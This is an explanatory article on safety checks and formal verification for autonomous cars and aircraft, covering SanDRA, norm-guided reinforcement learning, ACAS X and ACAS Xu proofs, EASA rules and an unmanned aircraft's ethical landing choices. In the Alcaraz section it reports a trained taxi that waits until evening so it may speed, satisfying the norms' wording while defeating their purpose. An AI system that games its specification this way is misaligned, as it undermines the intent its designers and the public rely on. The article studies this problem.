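SanDRA turns the car's data into a written description of the road, the car's movement and the vehicles nearby. It gives this description and any user request to a language model and prompts it for three manoeuvres, ranked from best to worst. Each manoeuvre combines a speed instruction (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane instruction (stay, move left or move right).

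A program then translates each manoeuvre into temporal logic. "Accelerate and stay in lane" becomes

G(*a* > 0.2 m/s²) ∧ G(in_current_lane)

where *a* is the car's acceleration and G again means "always". To each formula the program adds the traffic rules. Lin and colleagues used three German ones: keep a safe distance, do not brake abruptly without reason, and obey the speed limit.

The program then performs reachability analysis. It computes every position and speed the car could have over the next few seconds and removes those that would overlap with another vehicle or violate the formula. If none remain at some moment, the car cannot carry out the manoeuvre safely and legally, and the program tries the next proposal. SanDRA accepts the first proposal that leaves some positions and speeds available throughout the period, and an ordinary planner looks for a path within them.

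In one test, a car was approaching traffic lights in a German town at 7.7 m/s (28 km/h) and already slowing down. The user had asked it to "drive faster". OpenAI's GPT-4o made three proposals, in this order: accelerate into the right-hand lane, move right at a steady speed, or slow down in the current lane. SanDRA checked 2.5 seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds. Under the first proposal, the car had a few options left after 2.3 seconds but none after 2.4, because it would have hit the vehicle in front. A check covering only 2.3 seconds would have accepted this proposal. The second proposal also led to a collision.

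The third proposal passed the collision check but failed once Lin and colleagues added the traffic rules, because the car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. With no proposals left, SanDRA braked to a standstill using the fail-safe plan it computes alongside every decision. Lin and colleagues define a fail-safe action as a valid reason for abrupt braking, so this did not count as a violation, although the same braking would have if the language model had proposed it.

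### What the simulations found

Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier system in which a language model makes driving decisions with the help of stored experience but without a formal check. They used GPT-4o for SanDRA and ran each system 30 times in each of three simulated motorway settings. These are the results for four lanes of dense traffic:

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps obeying all three rules, out of 30 | Distance in runs without a collision | Steps in fail-safe mode |
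|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53% | 8.0 | 94.8 m | – |
| SanDRA, likely movements | 73% | 10.9 | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| SanDRA, likely movements and traffic rules | 97% | 19.9 | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, all possible movements | 100% | 14.1 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, all possible movements and traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

The "likely movements" versions assumed that other vehicles would hold their speed. The "all possible movements" versions allowed for everything the others could do within set limits, and neither had a collision in any of its 90 runs across the three settings. DiLu collided in 23 of its 90 runs. In the lightest traffic, the version of SanDRA with likely movements and no traffic rules collided in five runs, compared with two for DiLu. That difference could easily be chance, but a check that wrongly assumes other vehicles will hold their speed clearly does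 not prevent collisions.

The best version obeyed all three rules for only about 21 of the 30 steps. Lin and colleagues explain that most runs began with the car already too close to the one in front, so it was breaking the distance rule before SanDRA made a decision.

Each run also lasted only six seconds (30 steps of 0.2 seconds), so the 90 runs amount to nine minutes of driving. The simulator had no emergency manoeuvre, so a stronger version of its ordinary "slower" command stood in for the fail-safe plan.

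In a second experiment, on 800 recorded city scenes, at least one of GPT-4o's three proposals passed the collision check 99.8% of the time. Lin and colleagues left the traffic rules out of this check because many of the recorded drivers had broken them. Including the rules in the language model's instructions made it only slightly more likely to make a safe proposal, which is why SanDRA enforces them separately.

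Further training on recorded motorway driving raised the pass rate for first proposals to more than 99%. But drivers stayed in their lane in more than 98% of the recordings and never stopped, so the models may mainly have learned to stay in lane, which is usually safe.

GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to answer. In the town example, a car holding its initial speed would have travelled 43 metres by then, and the 2.5 seconds SanDRA was planning for would have passed. A smaller model on a local computer took 0.67 seconds. The safety check took 0.033 seconds, and checking all 12 possible manoeuvres was faster than waiting for the language model. SanDRA therefore does not need a language model to find a safe manoeuvre, but the model is useful for choosing among the safe ones, for example by considering the passenger's request.

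### What the check guarantees

SanDRA's guarantee does not depend on the quality of the language model. If the model suggests moving into a lane that is not free, the check still uses the vehicle positions that the car's sensors reported. The car will not cause a collision or break one of the encoded rules, provided that:

- The sensors detect every relevant road user and measure their positions within the stated error.
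- Other road users stay within the assumed limits. Lin and colleagues allowed for accelerations of up to 12 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage, but also assumed that others obey certain traffic rules.
- The formulas express the law correctly and use realistic values. For the safe distance, SanDRA assumes that the car reacts within 0.4 seconds and can brake at 6 m/s².
- The car starts in a safe state with a fail-safe plan available. The proof works by induction, so it has to start from such a state.

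Passing the check does not prove that a manoeuvre is safe. Computing exactly which states a car can reach is generally infeasible, so SanDRA computes a slightly larger set by treating the car as a point that can accelerate in any direction within limits. If that set is empty, the manoeuvre is impossible. If it is not empty, the manoeuvre might still require movements that a real car cannot make, such as sliding sideways. The planner then fails to find a path and the car needs its fail-safe plan, so the proof of safety depends on that plan.

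The check also covers only encoded rules. A car checked against SanDRA's three rules could drive past a stopped school bus and still pass the check.

### Building the norms into training

Developers can instead teach a system to follow norms during training. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a method in which programs representing several stakeholders exchange arguments about whether a norm applies. The learner then receives a penalty if it has broken a norm that applies.

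In the main example, an automated taxi must not stop on the road. The taxi company argues for an exception because taxis need to pick up passengers, but withdraws it for off-duty taxis. The police argue that the exception does not hold on a fast road or when there is a parking space nearby. If the taxi stops on the road beside an almost empty car park, the police argument defeats the company's, so the ban applies again and the system records a violation.

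The learner estimates the future reward and the future violations for each action separately. For a taxi whose customer is standing nearby, Alcaraz gives these values:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi first narrows its choice to the actions with the fewest violations and then takes the one with the highest reward, so it drives to the parking space at 50 km/h. This works like a rulebook that ranks the norms above the reward. No reward is large enough to make the taxi stop on the road, and the taxi always has an action to choose.

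Alcaraz tested the method on a grid of 100 squares. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi drove without violations and scored 77 out of a possible 79 points. The norms allowed a taxi with a passenger to speed in the evening if it was late. In a variant with no penalty for waiting for the passenger, the taxi waited until evening to collect its passenger and then drove fast, which broke no norm but defeated the norms' purpose.

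Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. He proposes that the learner should also try not to disregard norms that it has caused to lapse. This reduces the problem, but he knows of no method that rules it out.

After training, developers can remove the stakeholders' programs from the taxi, which keeps the stakeholders' information private and saves computing time. Investigators can reconnect the programs after an accident to see which norms applied. But without them, nothing checks the taxi's actions while it drives. Alcaraz leaves formal guarantees to future work. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), which surveys about 100 papers that used the same driving simulator, still lists safety guarantees among the unsolved problems.

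### Seeing a violation early enough

Training has an advantage when a violation lies beyond the period a check covers. Suppose a car begins to overtake a long lorry shortly before a no-overtaking sign. A planner that checks only the next two seconds won't detect the violation until the car is beside the lorry, when it may be too late to move back.

Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to estimate how well a car will later comply with a rule, given where it is now. They added this estimate to the cost function of an ordinary planner, which still generates the paths and excludes collisions. They used 100 recorded scenes from German motorways and placed a no-overtaking sign in each.

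The network's estimates began to fall about 70 metres before the sign, compared with 50 metres for a planner that only evaluated the rule directly. At 25 m/s, the extra 20 metres gives the car another 0.8 seconds. The estimates also fell earlier in the left lane, where a car needs more time to get back. But the network received the sign's position from up to 100 metres away, while the other planner detected it only from 50 metres, so the improvement may come partly from better information. Huang and colleagues compared maps of these estimates but did not report how many violations each planner committed. The estimates were unstable for a rule against driving faster than the traffic to the left, which depends on the movements of several vehicles.

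A learned estimate cannot guarantee that the car will get back in time. It could still work well alongside a formal check, because if the car moves over early, the check will have to stop it less often.

### Too strict or too lenient

In SanDRA's results, adding the traffic rules to a strict check that allowed for all possible movements reduced the distance covered by 21%, and the car spent about a quarter of its time in fail-safe mode. Some of this came from the unsafe starting positions, but similar positions arise on real motorways when drivers cut in and leave too small a gap.

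Looking further ahead makes a cautious check stricter still. If the car in front is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 12 m/s², then after 1.6 seconds it will be 15 metres behind where it would have been at a steady speed, and after 3 seconds it will be 43 metres behind. A check that allows for such braking over a long period would reject almost every manoeuvre in dense traffic. Lin and colleagues looked 1.6 seconds ahead when they allowed for all possible movements and 3 seconds ahead when they considered only likely ones.

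A check can also be too lenient. When SanDRA considered only the likely movements of other road users and applied no traffic rules, its safety depended largely on the language model. It rarely needed its fail-safe mode, but more than a quarter of its runs in dense traffic ended in a collision.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of such methods, explains that a check should always leave the car at least one permitted action, which is hard to ensure in complex traffic. One solution is to let the car enter a situation only if a prepared backup manoeuvre would work there, but this can rule out many useful situations. The backup also has to suit the road. Stopping may be reasonable in a town but dangerous on a motorway. Lin and colleagues suggest that on a motorway the car could instead follow the vehicle in front, using a cruise control that engineers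 have proved correct.

A car can also pass every safety check and still fail to reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore adds a check on whether the car can still complete its route after a decision. In *ROSE-Drive* (2026), the safety filter can slow the car without cancelling the manoeuvre, so the car can carry on afterwards.

If a check rarely intervenes, the language model could be driving well or the check could be too lenient, so the number of interventions is not enough to judge the check. Testers could distinguish the two by giving the check unsafe or illegal manoeuvres and counting how many it accepts.

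### Checks in vehicles already on the road

SanDRA has run only in simulation and on recorded traffic, and Lin and colleagues plan to try it on a research vehicle. Waymo already has driverless cars on public roads, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the paths its learned model produces. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software said that competitors who rely on a single end-to-end system are taking a risk, because even the best models hallucinate. He has a commercial reason to say so, since Waymo has spent more than 15 years on its own approach.

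Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, treats the clear rules in the traffic code as "invariants" that every driver must obey. It uses more flexible methods for matters such as how quickly to slow down after being cut off. Its software proposes many possible behaviours and then ranks them. This resembles SanDRA's division of work, though ranking alone does not exclude any behaviour.

These descriptions are general and come from the companies themselves. A "validation layer" could be anything from a formal proof to a second network that scores each path. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses in the weeks after the company published its description, so the layer evidently did not prevent every violation.

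## Aircraft collision avoidance and what has been proved about it

Companies have published little about the checks inside their driverless cars, but outsiders have examined one aircraft system in detail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led the development of ACAS X, a family of systems that detect an imminent collision and tell the pilot how to avoid it. A computer calculates the advice in advance and stores it in a table. Researchers have checked one such table against mathematical proofs at hundreds of billions of points. Others have proved properties of neural networks that could replace a similar table on unmanned aircraft.

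### Who gives way in the air

Right-of-way rules in the air mostly assume that pilots can see each other. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2024) sets out the rules for Europe. When two aircraft approach head-on, both turn right. A pilot overtaking another aircraft also turns right and keeps clear until well past it. When two aircraft of the same type converge, the one that has the other on its right gives way. When they are of different types, powered aeroplanes give way to airships, airships to gliders and gliders to balloons, so priority goes roughly to whichever can manoeuvre least. When two aeroplanes are coming in to land, the lower one goes first, but its pilot may not use this rule to cut in front of another on its final approach.

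A pilot with the right of way must hold her heading and speed, which makes her easier to avoid. But she remains responsible for doing whatever will best avert a collision, so she cannot simply fly on if the other pilot fails to give way.

Large airliners also carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which engineers began designing in the 1970s. According to ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, it usually issues a "resolution advisory", such as an instruction to climb, 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. Under the British version of the European rule, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the pilot must follow the advisory immediately, even if an air traffic controller has told her to do something else, unless that would endanger the aircraft. She must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once she reports the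 advisory, the controller may not try to change her path until she reports that the conflict is over.

The 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows why the advisory needs priority over the controller's instructions. One crew's advisory was to climb, but the crew obeyed the controller and descended. The other crew also descended, as its own advisory required.

When both aircraft have the equipment, the two systems coordinate so that their advisories are compatible. The CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* warns that a pilot who ignores an advisory also restricts the advice available to the other aircraft. That aircraft is then less protected than if the first one had carried no equipment. ICAO notes that some pilots ignore advisories or fly the opposite manoeuvre.

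### How ACAS X chooses its advice

TCAS bases its advice on the geometry of flight paths, while ACAS X models an encounter as a decision problem with probabilities and costs. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes how the ACAS X model estimates the chance that each aircraft will climb, descend or turn, with or without an advisory. The version for airliners can issue any of 16 main advisories, such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", or none.

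The designers gave each outcome a score. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, explain that a near mid-air collision has a large negative score and an advisory a small one. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The computer then works backwards from the end of an encounter, using the equation

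*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> [*r*(*s*, *a*) + Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the best expected score from situation *s*, *r* is the immediate score for giving advice *a*, and *P* is the probability that situation *s*′ comes next. In flight, the system looks up the table entries closest to the actual situation and interpolates between them. It may adjust the scores, for example because the ground is close, and then it picks the advice with the highest score.

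Suppose a near collision scores −1,000 and an advisory −1. If the system issues an advisory now, the risk of a near collision falls to 0.05%, so the expected score is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. If it waits a few seconds, there is an 80% chance that the other aircraft will turn away and no advisory will be needed. In the remaining 20% of cases, the system issues a late advisory that leaves a 0.4% risk, for a score of −1 − 4 = −5. The expected score for waiting is therefore 0.2 × −5 = −1, which is better than −1.5, so the system waits.

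Waiting raises the risk of a near collision from 0.05% to 0.08% but avoids an alert that is probably needless. The system would alert at once if a near collision were weighted about 2,700 times as heavily as an advisory. Pilots who get too many false alarms may stop trusting the system, so it is reasonable to accept some added risk to avoid them. But the table represents both the norm "do not disturb the pilot without need" and the norm against near collisions only as numerical penalties.

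Designers can treat reversals in the same way. Jeannin and colleagues say that the system should not switch too quickly between telling a pilot to climb and to descend, because this could confuse her. TCAS has a fixed rule that it must wait at least five seconds before a reversal. A decision problem can instead include a penalty for reversing. If continuing to climb carries a 2% risk of a near collision and descending carries 1.5%, their scores before the penalty are −20 and −15. The system will reverse its advice if the penalty is 3 but not if it is 8.

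The right-of-way rules have even less influence on the airliner version. All its advisories concern climbing and descending, so it cannot advise a right turn. The two penalties that Cleaveland and colleagues describe also do not depend on which aircraft should have given way.

Unlike learning from human conduct, this method uses pilots' behaviour only to make predictions. If many pilots ignored advisories, a network trained to imitate them would learn to ignore advisories too. The designers of ACAS X could instead enter a lower probability that the pilot will comply, and the computer would search for advice that still works, perhaps by alerting earlier. People still had to choose the scores, as engineers choose the weights in a car's cost function.

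### Comparing the table with proved safe regions

Jeannin and colleagues checked a version of the airliner table called run 13, in cooperation with its developers and with FAA funding. They could not prove that the table always prevents near collisions, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help. Instead, they worked out a "safe region" for each advisory, the set of situations in which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near collision.

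Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height and closing at 800 feet per second, or about 470 knots. One pilot gets an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. The model assumes that she accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g*, or about 8 ft/s². If *a* is this acceleration and *v* the required climb rate, her height gain after *t* seconds is

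½*at*<sup>2</sup> until she reaches the required rate, and *vt* − *v*<sup>2</sup>/2*a* afterwards.

She reaches it after about 3 seconds and has gained the necessary 100 feet after about 5.6. The other aircraft must not come within 500 feet horizontally before then, so the advisory is safe if the aircraft start at least 4,900 feet apart.

A slow response greatly increases the time and distance needed. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to react and, in the model's worst case, accelerates downwards at a third of *g* in the meantime, she needs about 17 seconds in all, so the aircraft must start about 14,100 feet apart. As with the safe-distance formula for cars, people must choose which values to assume, and the proof holds for whatever values they choose.

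Jeannin and colleagues built a model that combines the system's discrete decisions with equations for the aircraft's continuous motion. Using KeYmaera, the forerunner of KeYmaera X, they proved that there is no near collision if the system issues each advisory only within its safe region and the pilot complies. They then compared the system's advice with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 points in the table's grid, each a combination of distance, speed, direction and previous advice.

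| | Pilot responds after 3 seconds | Pilot responds at once |
|---|---|---|
| Advice safe, or no advice provably safe | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| Different advice would have been provably safe | 2.3% | 2.4% |

The second row contains more than 15 billion points for each type of pilot. The first row includes hopeless situations as well as safe ones, so the advice was safe at fewer than 97.7% of points. The 2.3% is not the chance of bad advice on a flight, because the grid has more points in dangerous situations and the researchers did not weight points by how often they occur. The slower pilot produces slightly fewer counterexamples, presumably because more situations become hopeless when the pilot reacts late.

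Some of the counterexamples were serious. In one, the pilot was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an aircraft 1,200 feet above her was descending at the same rate. They were 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. Without advice, they would have passed about 1,000 feet apart vertically. She followed the table's advice not to climb and levelled off, and the other aircraft came down to within 67 feet of her height. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve those estimates.

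Other counterexamples were marginal. In one, the system gave no advisory for a second too long, and the aircraft ended up 99.84 feet apart vertically, about two inches inside the 100-foot limit. Many of the counterexamples would not have occurred in real flight, because the model assumed that the pilot followed the same advisory forever, whereas ACAS X could have issued a later advisory to correct the first.

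The study also assumed perfect sensors and another aircraft that flew straight at a constant speed. It left out the adjustments made in flight to account for the ground and to coordinate with other equipped aircraft. It checked only the grid points, although interpolating between them can produce advice that is not the best choice at any of the surrounding points.

Jeannin and colleagues suggested three ways to use the safe regions in the system itself. Developers could give unsafe advice a prohibitive score when computing the table, adjust the scores in flight, or check each advisory and replace any that failed. The last method resembles SanDRA's check on a language model. It gives the strongest guarantee if the assumptions behind the safe regions hold, but it adds another component to the aircraft.

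Later proofs relaxed some of the assumptions. A longer version of the study by Jeannin, Ghorbal, Kouskoulas and others covers follow-up advisories. Cleaveland and colleagues treated the encounter as a game in which the other pilot can manoeuvre, even in ways that make a collision more likely. They proved that in certain situations there is always a manoeuvre that prevents a near collision. The proof assumes a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because a pilot can't be sure of escaping a more agile one. It doesn't show that the pilot will find the right manoeuvre. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses part of the original proof to show how engineers can transfer a safety result to a rewritten model without starting again.

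This work is useful, but the comparison has to be repeated for each new table. Jeannin and colleagues expected ACAS X to enter service around 2020. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's list *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* includes a May 2023 proposal to introduce the airliner version in European airspace. The percentages for run 13 therefore describe a table from the system's development and are little guide to how safe today's equipment is.

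### Neural networks that replace a table

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can advise turns. Its table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft equipment, so developers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table's scores in less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested an early prototype of these networks. Each network has 300 hidden units and takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speed of each aircraft. It scores five options: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. Which network the aircraft uses depends on its previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are at similar heights.

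These networks learn to imitate a computed table rather than human pilots, so developers can look up what a network should have advised. This is impossible for a car trained on human driving. However, a network that copies the table accurately will also copy any bad advice in it.

Before this study, developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. These tests leave gaps because distances and angles can take any value between the tested ones. A proof covers those values too, but it is hard to calculate. Each hidden unit is either on, when its input is positive and it outputs that input, or off, when it outputs zero. Once every unit's state is known, the network reduces to linear equations that computers solve easily, but 300 units have 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of states, a 91-digit number.

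Reluplex avoids checking most combinations of on and off states. To prove a property, it searches for an input that would violate it. It temporarily allows mismatches between the units' inputs and outputs, corrects them one at a time, and splits a unit into separate on and off cases only if repeated corrections fail. It also calculates limits on each unit's input. If a unit's input must lie between 1 and 3, for example, the unit is always on and doesn't need to be split. Often, only about 10% of the units had to be split.

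| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead | 42 for each kind | Proved for all |
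| Advice is consistent in four specific regions | 1 for each region | Proved for all |
| The network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 1 | Ran out of time |
| After a weak left turn, with a large vertical separation, the network advises only "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | False |

The counterexample to the last property was an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already suggested this problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row arose because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so one that has just advised a turn may continue to do so even when the other aircraft is far away. The developers decided that this was acceptable and did not treat the failures as faults. They may well be right, but they changed their view of a stated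 norm after seeing what the networks had learned.

### What one of these proofs leaves out

One proved property is that the network never reports that the way is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead, within set ranges of distance and speed. This guarantee is valuable because it covers every combination of inputs in those ranges. However, it does not specify which way to turn, so a network that always turned the aircraft towards the other's path could satisfy it.

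The property also concerns a single moment and includes no model of how either aircraft moves, so it would still hold if the other pilot turned the same way and the two collided. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with safe regions like those of Jeannin's team to verify that following the advice prevents collisions.

Like the proofs about cars, this one assumes the sensor readings are correct. Katz and colleagues partly addressed this by testing whether small input errors could change one network's advice at five sample points. The advice stayed the same at three points for the largest errors tested, but errors half that size could change it at the other two. The test did not cover a sensor missing an aircraft entirely. The proofs also had a small gap, because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic and its developers could not guarantee that rounding never affected a result.

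Verifiers have become much faster since 2017, when Reluplex needed more than four days of computing to prove the first property in the table for 41 networks. The ACAS Xu networks have since become a standard test in an annual competition for verifiers, and the best tools now settle most of these properties in seconds or minutes. Some can also check image-recognition networks with millions of parameters. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

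Even with faster tools, engineers must still state exactly what they want to prove. They can write "directly ahead" as a range of angles, but nobody has a formula that describes every image containing an aircraft. For networks that use camera images, researchers therefore usually prove that small changes to a particular image leave the network's answer unchanged. This does not prove that the network will recognize an aircraft in a different image.

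### How Europe proposes to approve learned functions

Developers of conventional aircraft software trace each requirement to the code that implements it. They can't do this with a trained network, because no specific line of code handles, for example, an aircraft directly ahead. EASA therefore proposes a different kind of evidence, which it calls learning assurance. Developers would have to show that their data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, that they controlled the training process, and that the network performs well on inputs that were not used in training.

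The first part is easier than usual for networks like those in ACAS Xu, because developers can generate examples from the table for any encounter it covers. Proofs such as those from Reluplex could support the last part. A network that recognizes aircraft in camera images would need much more evidence about its data, including pictures taken in haze and low sun.

EASA classifies learned functions by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 covers teams of humans and AI, including systems that EASA describes as making decisions automatically under a person's oversight. At Level 3, "advanced automation", the person may be remote or absent. A learned version of ACAS X on an airliner would probably count as Level 1 because it only advises the pilot. That would understate its influence, since pilots must follow the advice immediately unless doing so would endanger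 the aircraft.

Developers would also have to assess a system's ethics, alongside its safety and information security. The requirements in EASA's November 2025 presentation *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence* include avoiding unfair bias in the data and the trained model. Level 2 systems must also have no socially unacceptable characteristics and must not risk creating emotional attachment, encouraging addictive behaviour or manipulating the user.

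These requirements would suit a talking cockpit assistant better than a collision-avoidance system. The main ethical choice in ACAS X is how many needless alerts to accept to prevent one near collision, and none of them covers that choice directly. They also give little guidance on choosing where an unmanned aircraft should crash when it has to.

EASA's rules are still at the proposal stage. EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and allowed three months for comments. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon were in the group that helped develop it. According to Unmanned Airspace, a further proposal, due in 2026, is meant to apply this general framework to particular areas of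 aviation. EASA had not listed that proposal by the end of May.

Work on more autonomous systems is at an earlier stage. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a draft of its third concept paper. This guidance document adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules.

Industry is writing its own standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. A committee founded in 2019 and run jointly by SAE International and the European organization EUROCAE is developing the guidelines. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish them in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still lists the standard as under development.

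The standard will probably not settle how to approve systems trained by reinforcement learning. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's list of documents, gives a target date of June 2027 for a separate report on the gaps in this area. EASA may therefore finish its guidance on reinforcement learning before the industry has agreed how to meet it.

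## An unmanned aircraft that must choose the lesser harm

An unmanned aircraft that cannot reach a safe landing place has to choose where to come down. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster proposed a way to make that choice in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016). Their program ranks the aircraft's plans by the ethical principles each would breach and chooses the least bad one. They used model checking to prove that the program follows the ranking.

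*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes an earlier prototype. The aircraft could break the Rules of the Air, the aviation equivalent of a traffic code, to save a life, as a human pilot could. The researchers hoped that proofs about its choices would help regulators decide whether to approve it.

### A decision-maker above the flight controls

The prototype has two levels. The lower level is ordinary control software that makes the aircraft follow a route. The upper level is a "rational agent", a program that stores its beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. A belief is a statement about the aircraft or its surroundings, such as "the brakes have failed", and it may be false. A plan sets out how to reach a goal when the agent has certain beliefs.

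In normal flight the agent uses plans that programmers wrote in advance, which Dennis and colleagues assume have already been verified to obey the Rules of the Air. If no plan fits the situation, or the agent tries one and it fails, the agent requests more from a separate route planner. The planner returns several routes, each with a list of the principles it might breach. The agent picks the least bad route it has not yet tried and passes it to the flight controls.

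Each principle has a rank, and a higher number means a worse breach. The agent prefers the plan whose most serious breach has the lower rank. If the plans tie, it prefers the one with fewer breaches at that rank, and if they still tie, it compares the lower ranks in the same way. This resembles a rulebook with a complete order of priority, except that the agent considers only whether a plan breaches a principle, not how badly. The ranking can change with the phase of flight, because moving ten metres to the left may endanger people on the ground but be harmless in the air.

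### Running out of fuel

In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three places:

| Landing place | Principles at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), rule against flying below 500 feet (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), rule against flying below 500 feet (2) |
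| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), rule against flying below 500 feet (2) |

The field with people is the worst option because it has the only breach of rank 5. The other two options each have one breach of rank 4, but landing in the field with power lines also puts objects on the ground at risk, so the aircraft lands on the road.

The agent would make the same choice whether the chance of hitting someone in the second field was one in two or one in ten thousand, as long as the planner listed the risk. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner for cars would treat the two cases very differently because it multiplies harm by probability.

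The choice also depends on how the principles are worded. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes the scenario with four broader principles, which protect people, animals, the aircraft and property, in that order. Choosing either the field with power lines or the road breaches only the property principle, so the ranking cannot separate them. The longer list could separate them because it distinguished critical infrastructure from other objects.

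### What the model checker proved

The researchers used a model checker called AJPF. It checks the same program code that the agent will run, so engineers do not have to show that a separate model matches the code. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that AJPF does this checking in advance, so it does not slow the agent down. Whenever the agent could receive different information from outside, AJPF explores each possibility in turn.

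In one scenario used to check the prototype, another aircraft approaches head-on and does not give way. The unmanned aircraft turns right, as the rules require, but the other aircraft stays on a collision course. The planner then offers three plans. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2). Returning to base risks hitting the other aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing carries the same risk and might also hit objects on the ground (rank 3) and break the 500-foot rule (rank 2). In the worked example, the unmanned aircraft turns left, the other aircraft matches the turn again, and the unmanned aircraft returns to base.

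The checker allowed the intruder to appear or disappear at any moment, so it covered every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. For each principle *φ*, it tested a property that amounts to

G(B(the chosen plan breaches *φ*) → B(every other untried plan breaches *φ* or something at least as serious))

where G again means "always" and B means "the agent believes". All four properties held. Each took 21 to 25 seconds to check and involved only 54 states, and Dennis and colleagues say it remains an open question how well the method scales.

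These four properties do not fully establish that the agent takes the best plan. Suppose the left turn has failed and a faulty agent chooses the emergency landing over returning to base. The landing adds two more breaches, but the agent would still pass because both plans risk hitting the other aircraft. The researchers say that further properties of the same kind could rule this out.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that the 2016 study proved that the agent breached a principle only when all its other options were worse. The forced-landing scenario, which by then also included an empty field, had four possible landing places, and the checker tried all 16 combinations of available places. It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on a road only if it had no empty field to land in.

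### False beliefs and bad rankings

The proof shows that the agent picks the least bad plan given what it believes. If the planner misses people in a field, the agent will believe the field is empty and may land among them without violating the proved property. The prototype's planners were hard-coded for each scenario, so the study provides no evidence that a real planner could list the risks correctly.

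The proof also doesn't show that the ranking is right. The researchers based the prototype's scenarios on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In another of these scenarios, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of the airport staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft crossing ahead. The agent turns left, but if that way were blocked, it would turn towards the staff member, because the ranking treats hitting the manned aircraft as worse. Many people might agree with this order, but if the researchers had reversed it, the model checker could have proved just as easily that the agent followed the new order.

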